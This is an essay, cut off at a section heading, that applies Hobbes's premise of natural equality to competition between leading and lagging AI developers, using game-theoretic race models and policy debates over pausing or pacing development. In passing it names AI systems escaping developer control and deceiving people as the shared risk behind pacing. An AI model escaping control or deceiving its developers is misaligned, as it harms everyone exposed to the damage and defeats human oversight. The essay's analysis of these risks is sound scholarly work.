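# Hobbes's Premise of Natural Equality and AI Competition between Leaders and Followers

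## Hobbes's equality premise and why an AI race may break it

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who lived through the civil war of the 1640s and tried to explain why people need a government. He is best known for claiming that without one, they would be in a war of all against all. He derives this claim from several assumptions, including that people are roughly equal by nature. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so nobody can rely on strength alone for safety.

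Competition over artificial intelligence resembles Hobbes's state of nature in that no authority has power over all the companies and states trying to build the most capable AI systems, so nobody could order all of them to slow down at once. But these competitors are unequal. Some have much better systems, more money and more computing hardware than others. If Hobbes's conclusion depends on equality, it does not automatically apply to them, so it matters what role equality plays in his argument.

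### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes opens chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that people are roughly equal in ability. One man may be visibly stronger or quicker of mind than another, but all things considered, the difference never entitles him to a benefit that the other could not claim just as well. Physically, even the weakest man can kill the strongest, through "secret machination" or through "confederacy with others" who face the same danger. Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind. He argues that prudence is only experience, which everybody gains equally in equal time. He adds, at least half in jest, that almost everybody is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is ordinarily no better sign of an equal distribution. He makes an exception for science, which "very few have and but in few things". This exception makes the chapter harder to apply to AI,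 because scientific skill is a large part of what separates one developer from another.

Hobbes argues that because people are equal in ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it therefore become enemies. A man who plants and builds must then expect others to join forces and take his harvest, and perhaps his life or liberty too. Whoever takes it faces the same danger from others. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence".

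Distrust leads to what Hobbes calls anticipation, in which a man subdues others first, by force or trickery, until there is "no other power great enough to endanger him". Hobbes considers this ordinary self-preservation. Because some men enjoy conquest and pursue it much further than their safety requires, those who would rather stay "within modest bounds" have to expand too, since they could not hold out for long by defence alone.

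The outcome is war, by which Hobbes means the whole period in which people are known to be willing to fight, much as bad weather is an inclination to rain over many days and not a single shower. Nobody farms, builds or studies under such conditions, since nobody can be sure of keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that Hobbes gives people more motives for conflict than his argument needs. Competition for goods, fear for one's safety and love of glory would each produce conflict alone, and conflict comes faster in a population where people have different motives, because the fearful have the greedy and the proud to worry about.

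If one person in the state of nature could not be killed, and everybody knew it, the others would have no hope of beating him. They would submit, and his strength would produce a kind of order. Hobbes accepts this, and even says that irresistible power carries a right to rule. Equality prevents the war from ending this way. In *De Cive*, an earlier version of his political theory published in Latin in 1642, Hobbes says the war is perpetual because between equals it "cannot be ended by Victory". The conqueror remains in so much danger that it would be a miracle if even the strongest reached old age.

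The same premise gives everyone a reason to stop fighting. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan* Hobbes argues that nobody can be secure in this condition, "how strong or wise soever he be", and concludes that everyone ought to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it. A strong man who is no safer than his neighbours has reason to accept the same terms they would. But each person should give up his right to everything only "when others are so too", meaning equally willing, because anyone who disarms alone makes himself prey.

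### Equal strength and equal vulnerability

In *De Cive* (chapter 1, article 3), Hobbes asks the reader to consider how brittle the human body is, how strength and wisdom perish with it, and how easily the weakest man can kill the strongest. He then comes close to defining equality: "they are equalls who can doe equall things one against the other". Killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, so people who can kill each other are equals. If Hobbes has established anything, it is that people are equally vulnerable, because any of them can kill any other even if they are not equally strong.

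The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* states the assumption in two parts. People are similar enough that no one is invulnerable and no one can expect to dominate the rest. The first part can hold without the second, since a competitor might be easy to hurt and still have good reason to expect to dominate the others.

Hobbes did not think that people were equal in their powers. In "Hobbesian Equality", a chapter of Lloyd's *Hobbes Today* (2013), Kinch Hoekstra shows that Hobbes admits large inequalities in all four of the natural faculties he recognises (bodily strength, experience, reason and passion). François Peleau, a young French correspondent, raised the objection in a letter to Hobbes in 1656. The ability to kill also does not make people equal in any sense that would settle how they behave. Hoekstra imagines a fight in which Alpha has a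 6 in 10 chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma has a 4 in 10 chance of killing Alpha. If they have some idea of these odds, Alpha will advance and Gamma will retreat, and a pattern of dominance will develop even though each can kill the other. James Tyrrell mocked the inference from killing to equality in 1692, arguing that it would make a fly the natural equal of a pope who had choked on it, provided the fly had meant to kill him.

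Treating death as infinitely bad would make the risks to Alpha and Gamma equally intolerable, because a 1 in 10 chance and a 9 in 10 chance of an infinite loss are both infinitely bad. In a chapter in Lloyd, Hoekstra rightly finds this defence of Hobbes inadequate. People risk death by crossing busy roads to buy sweeter fruit, and Hobbes knew that they sometimes prefer death to dishonour.

The better defence of Hobbes's argument relies on repetition. Suppose that Alpha is much the stronger, with only a 1 in 10 chance of dying in any given fight, and that there is a fight every day. His chance of surviving a week is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent, and his chance of surviving thirty days is about 4 per cent. His advantage in each fight does not keep him safe over many, so he too should prefer a government. On Hoekstra's account in the Lloyd volume, the argument rests on this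 shared preference and almost not at all on equality. Hobbes needs only the absence of natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest".

This seems the right way to read him, but the conclusion then requires that the fights keep coming. If a single victory ended the contest for good, Alpha's 9 in 10 chance would look rather attractive. The conclusion also requires that winning does not make the next fight safer, yet Hobbes says that power is like fame, "increasing as it proceeds", because a reputation for power attracts followers who want protection. If each victory halved the risk of the next fight (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on), Alpha's chance of surviving every fight would be about 81 per cent. Anticipation would then be a good bet, even though he would still be vulnerable in each fight.

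### Equality as a condition of peace

Two chapters later, Hobbes gives equality a different role. The ninth of his laws of nature, by which he means rules of reason that lead to peace, is "That every man acknowledge other for his Equall by Nature". He calls breaking this rule pride. The rule holds whether or not people are in fact equal. Even if nature has made men unequal, Hobbes argues, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, and therefore "such equalitie must be admitted". He argues similarly in *De Cive* that unequal people would fight over who should rule, so peace requires them to regard each other as equals.

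Hoekstra, writing in Lloyd, argues that Hobbes's concern with equality centres on people's refusal to be treated as inferiors. Anyone who insists on his superiority risks provoking them. On this reading, telling someone that he is your equal is more like offering peace than measuring his abilities, and the strong can do it sincerely without believing that the weak are strong. Curran (2012), in *Hobbes on Equality*, accepts that Hobbes used equality in this way but argues that he also believed in it.

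Other commentators approach the premise through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton both published books on Hobbes in 1986, and Hoekstra cites them, along with David Gauthier, on the comparison between the natural condition and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which self-interest leads both players to an outcome they both dislike. Kavka treats the natural condition as hypothetical and holds that the covenant people would make in it should guide them now, though Hoekstra sees little evidence that Hobbes thought so. On such a reading, equality matters because it ensures that nobody in the imagined situation would do better by refusing the covenant. Someone strong enough to manage without the covenant would be a serious problem for this reading.

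So a contest between unequals can go wrong for Hobbes's reasons if the weaker side can hurt the stronger one, or if it is harmless for now but refuses any settlement that would make its inferiority permanent. An offer to freeze AI development with the leader ahead could fail for the second reason even if the follower could not hurt the leader.

### Were states ever equal?

AI competitors are organisations, so Hobbes's remarks on states are the natural comparison. Hobbes answers readers who doubt that the war of all against all ever existed by pointing to kings. Because kings are independent of one another, they stand at all times "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the passage helped to make Hobbes the standard example of a "realist" in international relations.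 He adds that this condition is much less miserable than war between individuals, because the sovereign's subjects can still work behind the frontier. Hoekstra infers that nobody urgently needs to escape this natural condition.

States were never equal in the way Hobbes thought individuals were. Hoekstra's chapter in Lloyd observes that Hobbes could not have believed that any commonwealth can easily destroy any other. Individuals were equal because each has one brittle body and has to sleep, but a kingdom has no such weak point. Of Hobbes's grounds for equality, only "confederacy" applies to states, since weak states can band together against a strong one. Nuclear weapons later gave a few states something nearer to the individual's power to kill. When Hobbes discusses groups in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he writes about margins instead of equality. He says that the number of people a group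 needs for its security depends on the enemy it fears, and that between small groups a small addition to one side is enough to decide the victory.

The gladiators therefore show that a posture of war can continue after the parties stop being equals, as long as no common power stands over them. Inequality may still affect how they act, since a gladiator who is much bigger than his opponent may reasonably fight differently from one who is not.

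### The AI race as a game

The competitors in AI are mainly companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and the governments that regulate them and take an interest in their success. They compete for customers, researchers and specialised chips. Some also think the stakes are much larger, because a system that could do most intellectual work, including research on its own successors, might give whoever had it first a superiority that rivals could not overcome. A government can restrain the companies on its own territory, but nobody can restrain both the American and Chinese governments.

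The more capable competitor is the leader, and the less capable one is the follower. The capability gap between them can be measured in months, test scores or computing power, and these measures can give different results. Outsiders see only part of the gap, because a company may hold back its best system. The word "manifest" in Hoekstra's condition therefore matters, because a follower has no reason to lose hope over a lead that nobody can see.

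Racing here means developing at full speed. A competitor that pauses stops work on new capabilities, while one that paces itself advances only as fast as its safety work does. Much of the case for pausing or pacing rests on a shared risk, one that harms all competitors no matter who causes it. The standard example is an AI system that escapes its developer's control and does damage everywhere. This risk has no close parallel among Hobbes's individuals, who fear each other's intentions. AI developers also have reason to fear mistakes, both their competitors' and their own.

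In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the result can be bad for every player. Each pair in the table below gives the leader's payoff first and then the follower's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

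| Game | Both pause | Only the leader races | Only the follower races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Assurance game | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| An unequal game | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. A player who races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. In the assurance game, a player who races alone gets only 2, perhaps because an accident would hit the racer too. This game has two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and which one the players reach depends on whether they trust each other. Repeated play can build that trust, but Hoekstra doubts that it would in Hobbes's natural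 condition, because such cooperation has to start with low-stakes encounters and the first encounter there may be fatal. The same doubt applies to an AI race if its early rounds could settle the whole contest.

In both of these games, the two players rank the outcomes in the same way, which is roughly how Hobbes's equality enters such a model. In the last row, their rankings differ. The leader is far enough ahead that pausing alone still leaves it with 2, and it does better by pausing whatever the follower does, while the follower does better by racing whatever the leader does. In equilibrium the leader pauses and the follower races, which neither of the equal games predicts. But if the lead shrinks until pausing alone is worth 0 to the leader, both race again.

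There are four main views of what unequal competitors will do. The first is that a leader with a comfortable margin can show restraint and will give up part of its lead for safety. The second is that a follower that expects to lose by being careful will gamble, since it gives up little by being reckless. The third, which is closer to Hobbes's idea of anticipation, is that a leader will press for dominance while its advantage lasts, so that nobody can threaten it later. The fourth is that the weak can still destroy the strong, through attack, sabotage or an accident with their own AI systems, so a leader is much less safe than its lead suggests.

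## The view that a leader can afford restraint

A company that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend most of that year testing its system and finding out why earlier versions misbehaved, and still finish first. If two companies are level, every month that one spends on safety puts it a month behind the other. If this is right, inequality relieves some of the pressure that Hobbes thought equality creates. Hobbes thought modest men could not survive for long by defence alone, but a leader can hold back for as long as it stays ahead.

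Policy writers often defend a lead on the grounds that it leaves room for restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to stay well ahead of China, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two is very different from one of a month or two. The longer lead, he wrote, "means at least a reasonable margin to get safety right".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for about as much time in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn much more from them. An extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems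 to pursue the goals people intend) could now "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how much of its lead a team would give up for safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

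A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. When a rival wins safely, the losing teams get 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much better it is for a team to win safely than to see a rival do so. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the gap between the top two teams D. To beat a leader that has chosen safety level s, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. It would then win, and its payoff would be about s − D, the chance that its system works. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

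s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible because s is also its chance of success. But if it sets s above D/e, the follower will overtake it. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70 per cent of the time. If e = 0.5, the same gap gives a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. At that level of enmity, a gap of 0.5 would be enough for complete safety. If the two teams are equal, D is 0, so the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain unless the enmity is exactly zero. Hobbes's equality produces the worst possible result in this model, and any inequality improves on it.

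With e = 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety. With e = 0.5, it can spend twice its lead, because the follower would also rather lose than win with a very dangerous system. When e is below 1, D/e is the safest of several equilibria. A follower that is going to lose anyway is no worse off if it lowers its own safety level, and this would force the leader to lower its level too. But the follower would then risk winning with a system it would rather not have built, so it seems reasonable to expect the safest equilibrium.

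This is more reassuring if leads are usually large. If two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third, and with e = 1 the average chance of disaster is two thirds. The lead tends to be smaller when more teams compete. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is a sixth, and the average chance of disaster rises to five sixths.

The two teams would be safer if they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Both would then choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be a half. Knowing the capabilities makes the winner safer only if the gap is more than 0.5, which happens in one race in four. In the other three, the teams learn that the race is close and cut their precautions. In this model, the view that a leader can exercise restraint therefore holds only for clear leaders, who are a minority.

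*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a leader could also become safer without a longer lead. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a share of any enormous profits they make from AI. Suppose that each team pledges half of its winnings, and that every team values donated winnings at 60 per cent of winnings it keeps. With e = 1, a safe win is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, which has the same effect as reducing e to 0.625. A leader with a gap of 0.3 would raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48, because the follower now has less to gain from overtaking.

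In the model, every team chooses a safety level once, the more capable team wins, and the race ends. This is very favourable to the leader, because the follower never catches up and the leader never has to worry about what the follower would do if it did.

### When the follower can catch up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a finishing line. Two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from speed 0 (pausing) to speed 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) tends to rise with the leader's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently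 ends both firms' profits.

A firm cannot remove this danger just by pausing, because its existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up. The follower adds nothing to the hazard while it is behind. This assumption also favours the leader, since in reality a careless follower with a weaker system might well cause a disaster.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, the follower races whenever it is behind, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until the threshold or the follower catches up. The leader may choose to pause at once, later or never. Once the firms are level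 and the threshold is not too far behind, they wait for it to catch up and then advance with it at speed g.

So restraint hurts the leader here, because it lets the follower catch up. Whether restraint is still worthwhile depends on the hazard. The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as the changing hazard does.

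If both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, so joint pacing is better for them if the effective hazard is at least that high. If only the leader slows down, it loses more, (1 − g)α, because the follower's progress continues to hurt it as before. A leader that expects the follower never to stop will therefore slow down only if the effective hazard is higher than this second amount. The middle column of the table gives these cutoffs for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

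| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Either both firms race or they follow the pacing pattern |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | The pacing pattern survives; permanent racing by both does not |

In these equilibria, each firm responds only to the current values of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so trust would not help. But the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. The same hazard might be far too high for everybody else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms took other people's losses into account.

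Between the two cutoffs, the firms are closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A firm whose rival is willing to pace does better by pacing too, because if it raced, its rival would see this and race too.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower has 0.1. Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety progress. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time but keeps racing, so the leader has to race again, having exchanged its lead only for some safe time. The slowdown earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the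 leader race.

If the follower were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would give the leader about 0.370, clearly more than racing would. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Despite its lead, the leader is in much the same position as the people Hobbes advised to disarm only if others would too.

A longer lead can even make restraint less attractive. With the same numbers, a leader on the threshold that is more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by slowing down at once, even if it knows that the follower will pace once they are level. Until the follower catches up, the leader is slowing alone, and it loses more by doing so than it gains from the hazard it avoids. It benefits only once both pace, and a longer lead means a longer wait for that.

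This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, because their leader wins the race while being careful. A careful leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has to let the follower catch up, because anyone who stays at the safety threshold moves more slowly than a rival at full speed. A longer lead leaves more time for safety if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system wins for good, but if the competition continues, it also gives the leader more to lose.

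Restraint also fails when safety is far behind. The leader would have to pause for a long time before the threshold reached it, and meanwhile it would give up growth, let the follower close the gap and still face most of the danger from its existing systems. Racing on therefore looks better to the leader, even as the chance of disaster rises. This is rather worrying, because the leader has the least reason to stop when outsiders would most want it to. A leader that waits for clear evidence of danger before slowing down may find that it is already too far ahead of safety for a pause to be worthwhile.

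Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by staying on the safety threshold for a while before it races again, even against a rival that never stops racing. This is the best case for the view that a leader can hold back without losing out, because the leader does not need to trust the follower. However, a leader that starts above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, they fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller hazard is then enough to support pacing, because a firm loses little by keeping to the speed of safety research when that research moves almost as fast as the firm can. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, joint racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards, even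 as the speed of safety research approaches the maximum speed of development.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far, each firm could see immediately when the other sped up. This is unrealistic because AI companies often have better models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the new model earns nothing, adds nothing to the hazard, and is unknown to the rival.

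Suppose the two firms are level and pacing, and each will race forever if it sees the other racing. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag, L, gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If both then race at full speed, the rival's retaliation does not close the gap, and the first firm keeps its lead and the extra profits until a disaster happens.

The length of the lag again matters only for some levels of hazard. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms can pace only if the lag is short enough, provided that the hazard stays below the upper cutoff however far capabilities run ahead of safety. Whatever the lag, they will not pace if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and can pace if it is at or above the upper one.

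Suppose that the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same. Pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. Cheating on this arrangement would be worth about 0.345 if the rival noticed at once, so neither firm would do it. But the value of cheating rises with the lag before the rival notices, and reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61 units of time, when the cheat would be about 0.3 ahead. With any longer lag, cheating is worth more than pacing, and joint pacing breaks down.

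A firm that wants to pace can therefore benefit from letting others inspect its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing evaluators inside the companies, from an organisation such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, could shorten or remove the lag. Amodei proposes the same thing as the first step of his plan. Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and would check how a company trains its models as well as how the finished ones behave. A leader would allow this partly out of self-interest, because a follower that can see the leader keeping to the agreed pace has less reason to race in secret.

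Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes the race safer. Competitors in the earlier model choose a safety level once, so learning that the race is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can respond to each other, so seeing a rival's progress lets them punish cheating and reward restraint. Transparency should therefore help AI developers if they can still react to what they learn, but it would not help much if one sprint could decide the race before rivals detected it.

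### Does restraint give the lead away?

The usual objection is that restraint lets the follower win. Leavy (2026) makes this charge in the headline of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and agrees with President Trump, who opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins".

The objection is correct about a leader that gives up more than its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose the gap is 0.3, e = 1, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it will, since losing is worth nothing to it. The leader then loses, and the chance of disaster is over 90 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.3.

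Amodei accepts such a limit. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects could move ahead and seriously endanger national security. But he also wants an extra year or two, and the American lead in research may be only a few months. If only the United States slows down, and it reaches the critical models a year later as a result, a lead of a few months will not cover the delay.

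To close this difference, Amodei wants to widen the lead. He would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and prevent the theft of models. Kumari reports that Amodei expects these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. He also hopes for an agreement with China, but thinks one limiting the overall speed of AI development would be very hard to get because the incentive to break it could be enormous. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he wants the United States to be able to slow down without having to trust the follower.

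Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that the lead is already larger than it looks. By pacing he means running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power spent on it, while continuing to deploy AI. He argues that the important American advantage is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. (Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, and 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5.)

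If this estimate is right, the United States can give up a research lead and then regain it. Suppose an American lab lets a three-month lead disappear while it works on safety. At 1.9 times its rival's speed, it gains 0.9 months on the rival every month, so it could rebuild the lead in a little over three months. Parrack adds that the surplus of computing power is useful even if research never speeds up. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would still have about 17 times as much left over as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

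Parrack discusses several weak points in the argument. China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. Kumari also reports that Chinese companies have become better at getting results from limited computing power, which would make the American advantage smaller than the difference in chip numbers. And if China reached a decisive system during the slowdown, speeding up again might not recover the lead, even with nine times China's computing power.

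Many safety measures would set the United States back much less than a year's slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost the country perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. The post treats a full pause separately, noting that most people who discuss one want China to pause too. The estimate seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing and basic precautions would lose the race, but it does not show that the United States could slow down alone for a year or two without losing.

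Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow a developer as much as it seems to. At least one leading developer, OpenAI, has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might be no slower overall than a sprint. This is plausible, but it applies only to the care a developer would take out of self-interest. The harder cases are those in which more safety means slower progress.

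How a country gets its lead also matters. *chanamessinger s shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Aschenbrenner wants a lead to avoid a close race in which everyone abandons caution. But staying ahead of an improving rival can require the leader to develop faster too, which brings forward the dangers that the lead was supposed to give it time to deal with. Better security avoids this problem because it slows the follower without speeding up the leader. It may also be necessary to have a lead at all. Parrack points out that if China can steal American models or copy the methods behind them, it could make up much of the difference overnight, and the United States could not rely on having any time to spend on safety.

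## The view that a follower gambles

A reckless follower could cause a disaster however careful the leader is, but Fudenberg and Koh's model rules this out. The opposite view is that the follower is more dangerous than the leader, because a competitor that will lose by playing safe gives up little by taking risks.

Suppose the leader will finish a race with a score of 10. The follower can use a reliable method that always scores 8, or a risky one that scores 12 half the time and 4 the other half. Both methods average 8, but the follower can win only with the risky one, which beats the leader half the time. A follower that cared only about winning would still choose the risky method if it scored 12 only three times in ten, even though its average would fall to 6.4. The leader has no reason to gamble because it is already winning.

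The choice is harder if the gamble could end in a disaster. Suppose the risky method now wins three times in ten, loses six times in ten and causes a disaster one time in ten. As before, e is enmity, the harm to the follower of losing to a rival, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The follower is certain to lose with the reliable method, so its expected harm is e. With the risky method, the expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6e, which is lower if e is more than 0.25. A follower that minds losing only a tenth as much as it minds a disaster will therefore choose the reliable method and lose.

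Hobbes thought that people's hope of getting what they want came from their equal ability. A gamble can give a weaker competitor the same hope, so a race may stay dangerous after the competitors are no longer equal. But the follower could also give up instead of gambling.

### When a follower cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a paper marked as preliminary, models a race between two states to use a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In each period, both states decide simultaneously whether to use the technology and how capable a version to use, up to their own knowledge level. A state at level 2 can wait, use a level-1 version that it understands well, or use a level-2 version at the limit of its knowledge. At the end of each period, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level,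 so a follower may catch up by waiting.

An attempt to use the technology can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly. More capable versions are less likely to fail harmlessly. The chance of disaster is higher when a state works at the limit of its knowledge than when it stays one level below. A follower at level 1 can build only the version at its limit, so its only cautious option is to wait. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer fail or cause a disaster.

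If both states make an attempt in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss decides between equal versions. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. The game ends when a state wins or causes a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. If neither state ever succeeds, each gets a payoff between 0 and −e. Apart from the range of e, these are the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model with 1 subtracted from each. Here e is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

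In one example, Stafford and colleagues set the chance of disaster at 1 per cent for a cautious attempt and 11 per cent for an attempt at the limit. Suppose that 14 per cent of attempts with a level-1 version settle the race, by victory or disaster. The leader is at level 2 and keeps using the cautious version, while the follower is at level 1. For simplicity, neither learns anything more.

Each attempt by the leader then has a 13 per cent chance of beating the follower and a 1 per cent chance of disaster, which costs the follower 0.01 + 0.13e on average. An attempt by the follower has a 3 per cent chance of winning, which costs it nothing, and an 11 per cent chance of disaster, which costs it 0.11. Both kinds of attempt are equally likely to settle the race, so the follower should join in if

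0.11 < 0.01 + 0.13e, or equivalently e > 0.77.

With e = 0.8, the follower gambles, even though its attempts are almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. It holds back if e = 0.5, or if e = 0.8 but its technology is a little worse. For example, if a level-1 version settled the race in only 12 per cent of attempts, the follower would win one attempt in a hundred and would gamble only if e were above 0.91.

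In this example, the race ends in disaster about 43 per cent of the time when the follower gambles, compared with about 7 per cent when it holds back. If the follower reached level 2, it too could use the cautious version, and the chance of disaster would fall back to about 7 per cent. Equality therefore lowers the danger here, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is the most dangerous case. The leader in their model can prevent a gamble by choosing a safety level that makes overtaking unattractive. This does not work in Stafford and colleagues' model, because a follower can win by luck while it is still behind.

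The general result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology settles the race. Stafford and colleagues prove it for cases where cautious attempts are safe enough, attempts at the limit are moderately risky, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. They always analyze the safest equilibrium.

| Enmity × effectiveness of level-1 technology | The follower | Chance of disaster |
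|---|---|---|
| High | Cuts corners | Higher with a gap than with a tie |
| Intermediate | Waits until it catches up | Higher with a tie than with a gap |
| Low | Waits, as the leader does, until somebody has mastered the technology | Zero in both cases |

In the middle row, a tie is more dangerous because both states start making attempts once they are level, which leaves less time for either to master the technology first. The model has only one size of gap before mastery, so a follower counts as close if its older technology can still win. Stafford and colleagues compare the two states to runners and conclude that "capable but frustrated laggards are dangerously motivated to take risks". In their comparison, runners who are level have too much to lose by cheating and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may think that cutting a corner is the only way to win.

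Hostility has a simpler effect, because more of it never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to develop a weapon before the United States, but Russia might. They suggest that Russia's effort to build more tactical nuclear weapons than other countries could be an example of a follower taking more risk.

A reckless follower can also make the leader less careful. The leader may use a more dangerous version itself to win before the follower causes a disaster. This is a problem for the view that a leader can safely hold back, since even a leader that is sure of its own safety measures may decide that waiting has become too dangerous.

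Safety research can make the race more dangerous by making a gamble acceptable to a follower that would otherwise have waited. In another of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is only 0.3, both states always use the most capable version they can if an attempt at the limit has less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the follower waits and the leader uses the cautious version unless the follower catches up. Research that lowered the risk of each such attempt from 18 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 9 to about 17 per cent. A large enough improvement would make the race safer. At high enmity, even a small one is more likely to help, because the states would have taken the risk anyway.

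### When a follower gives up

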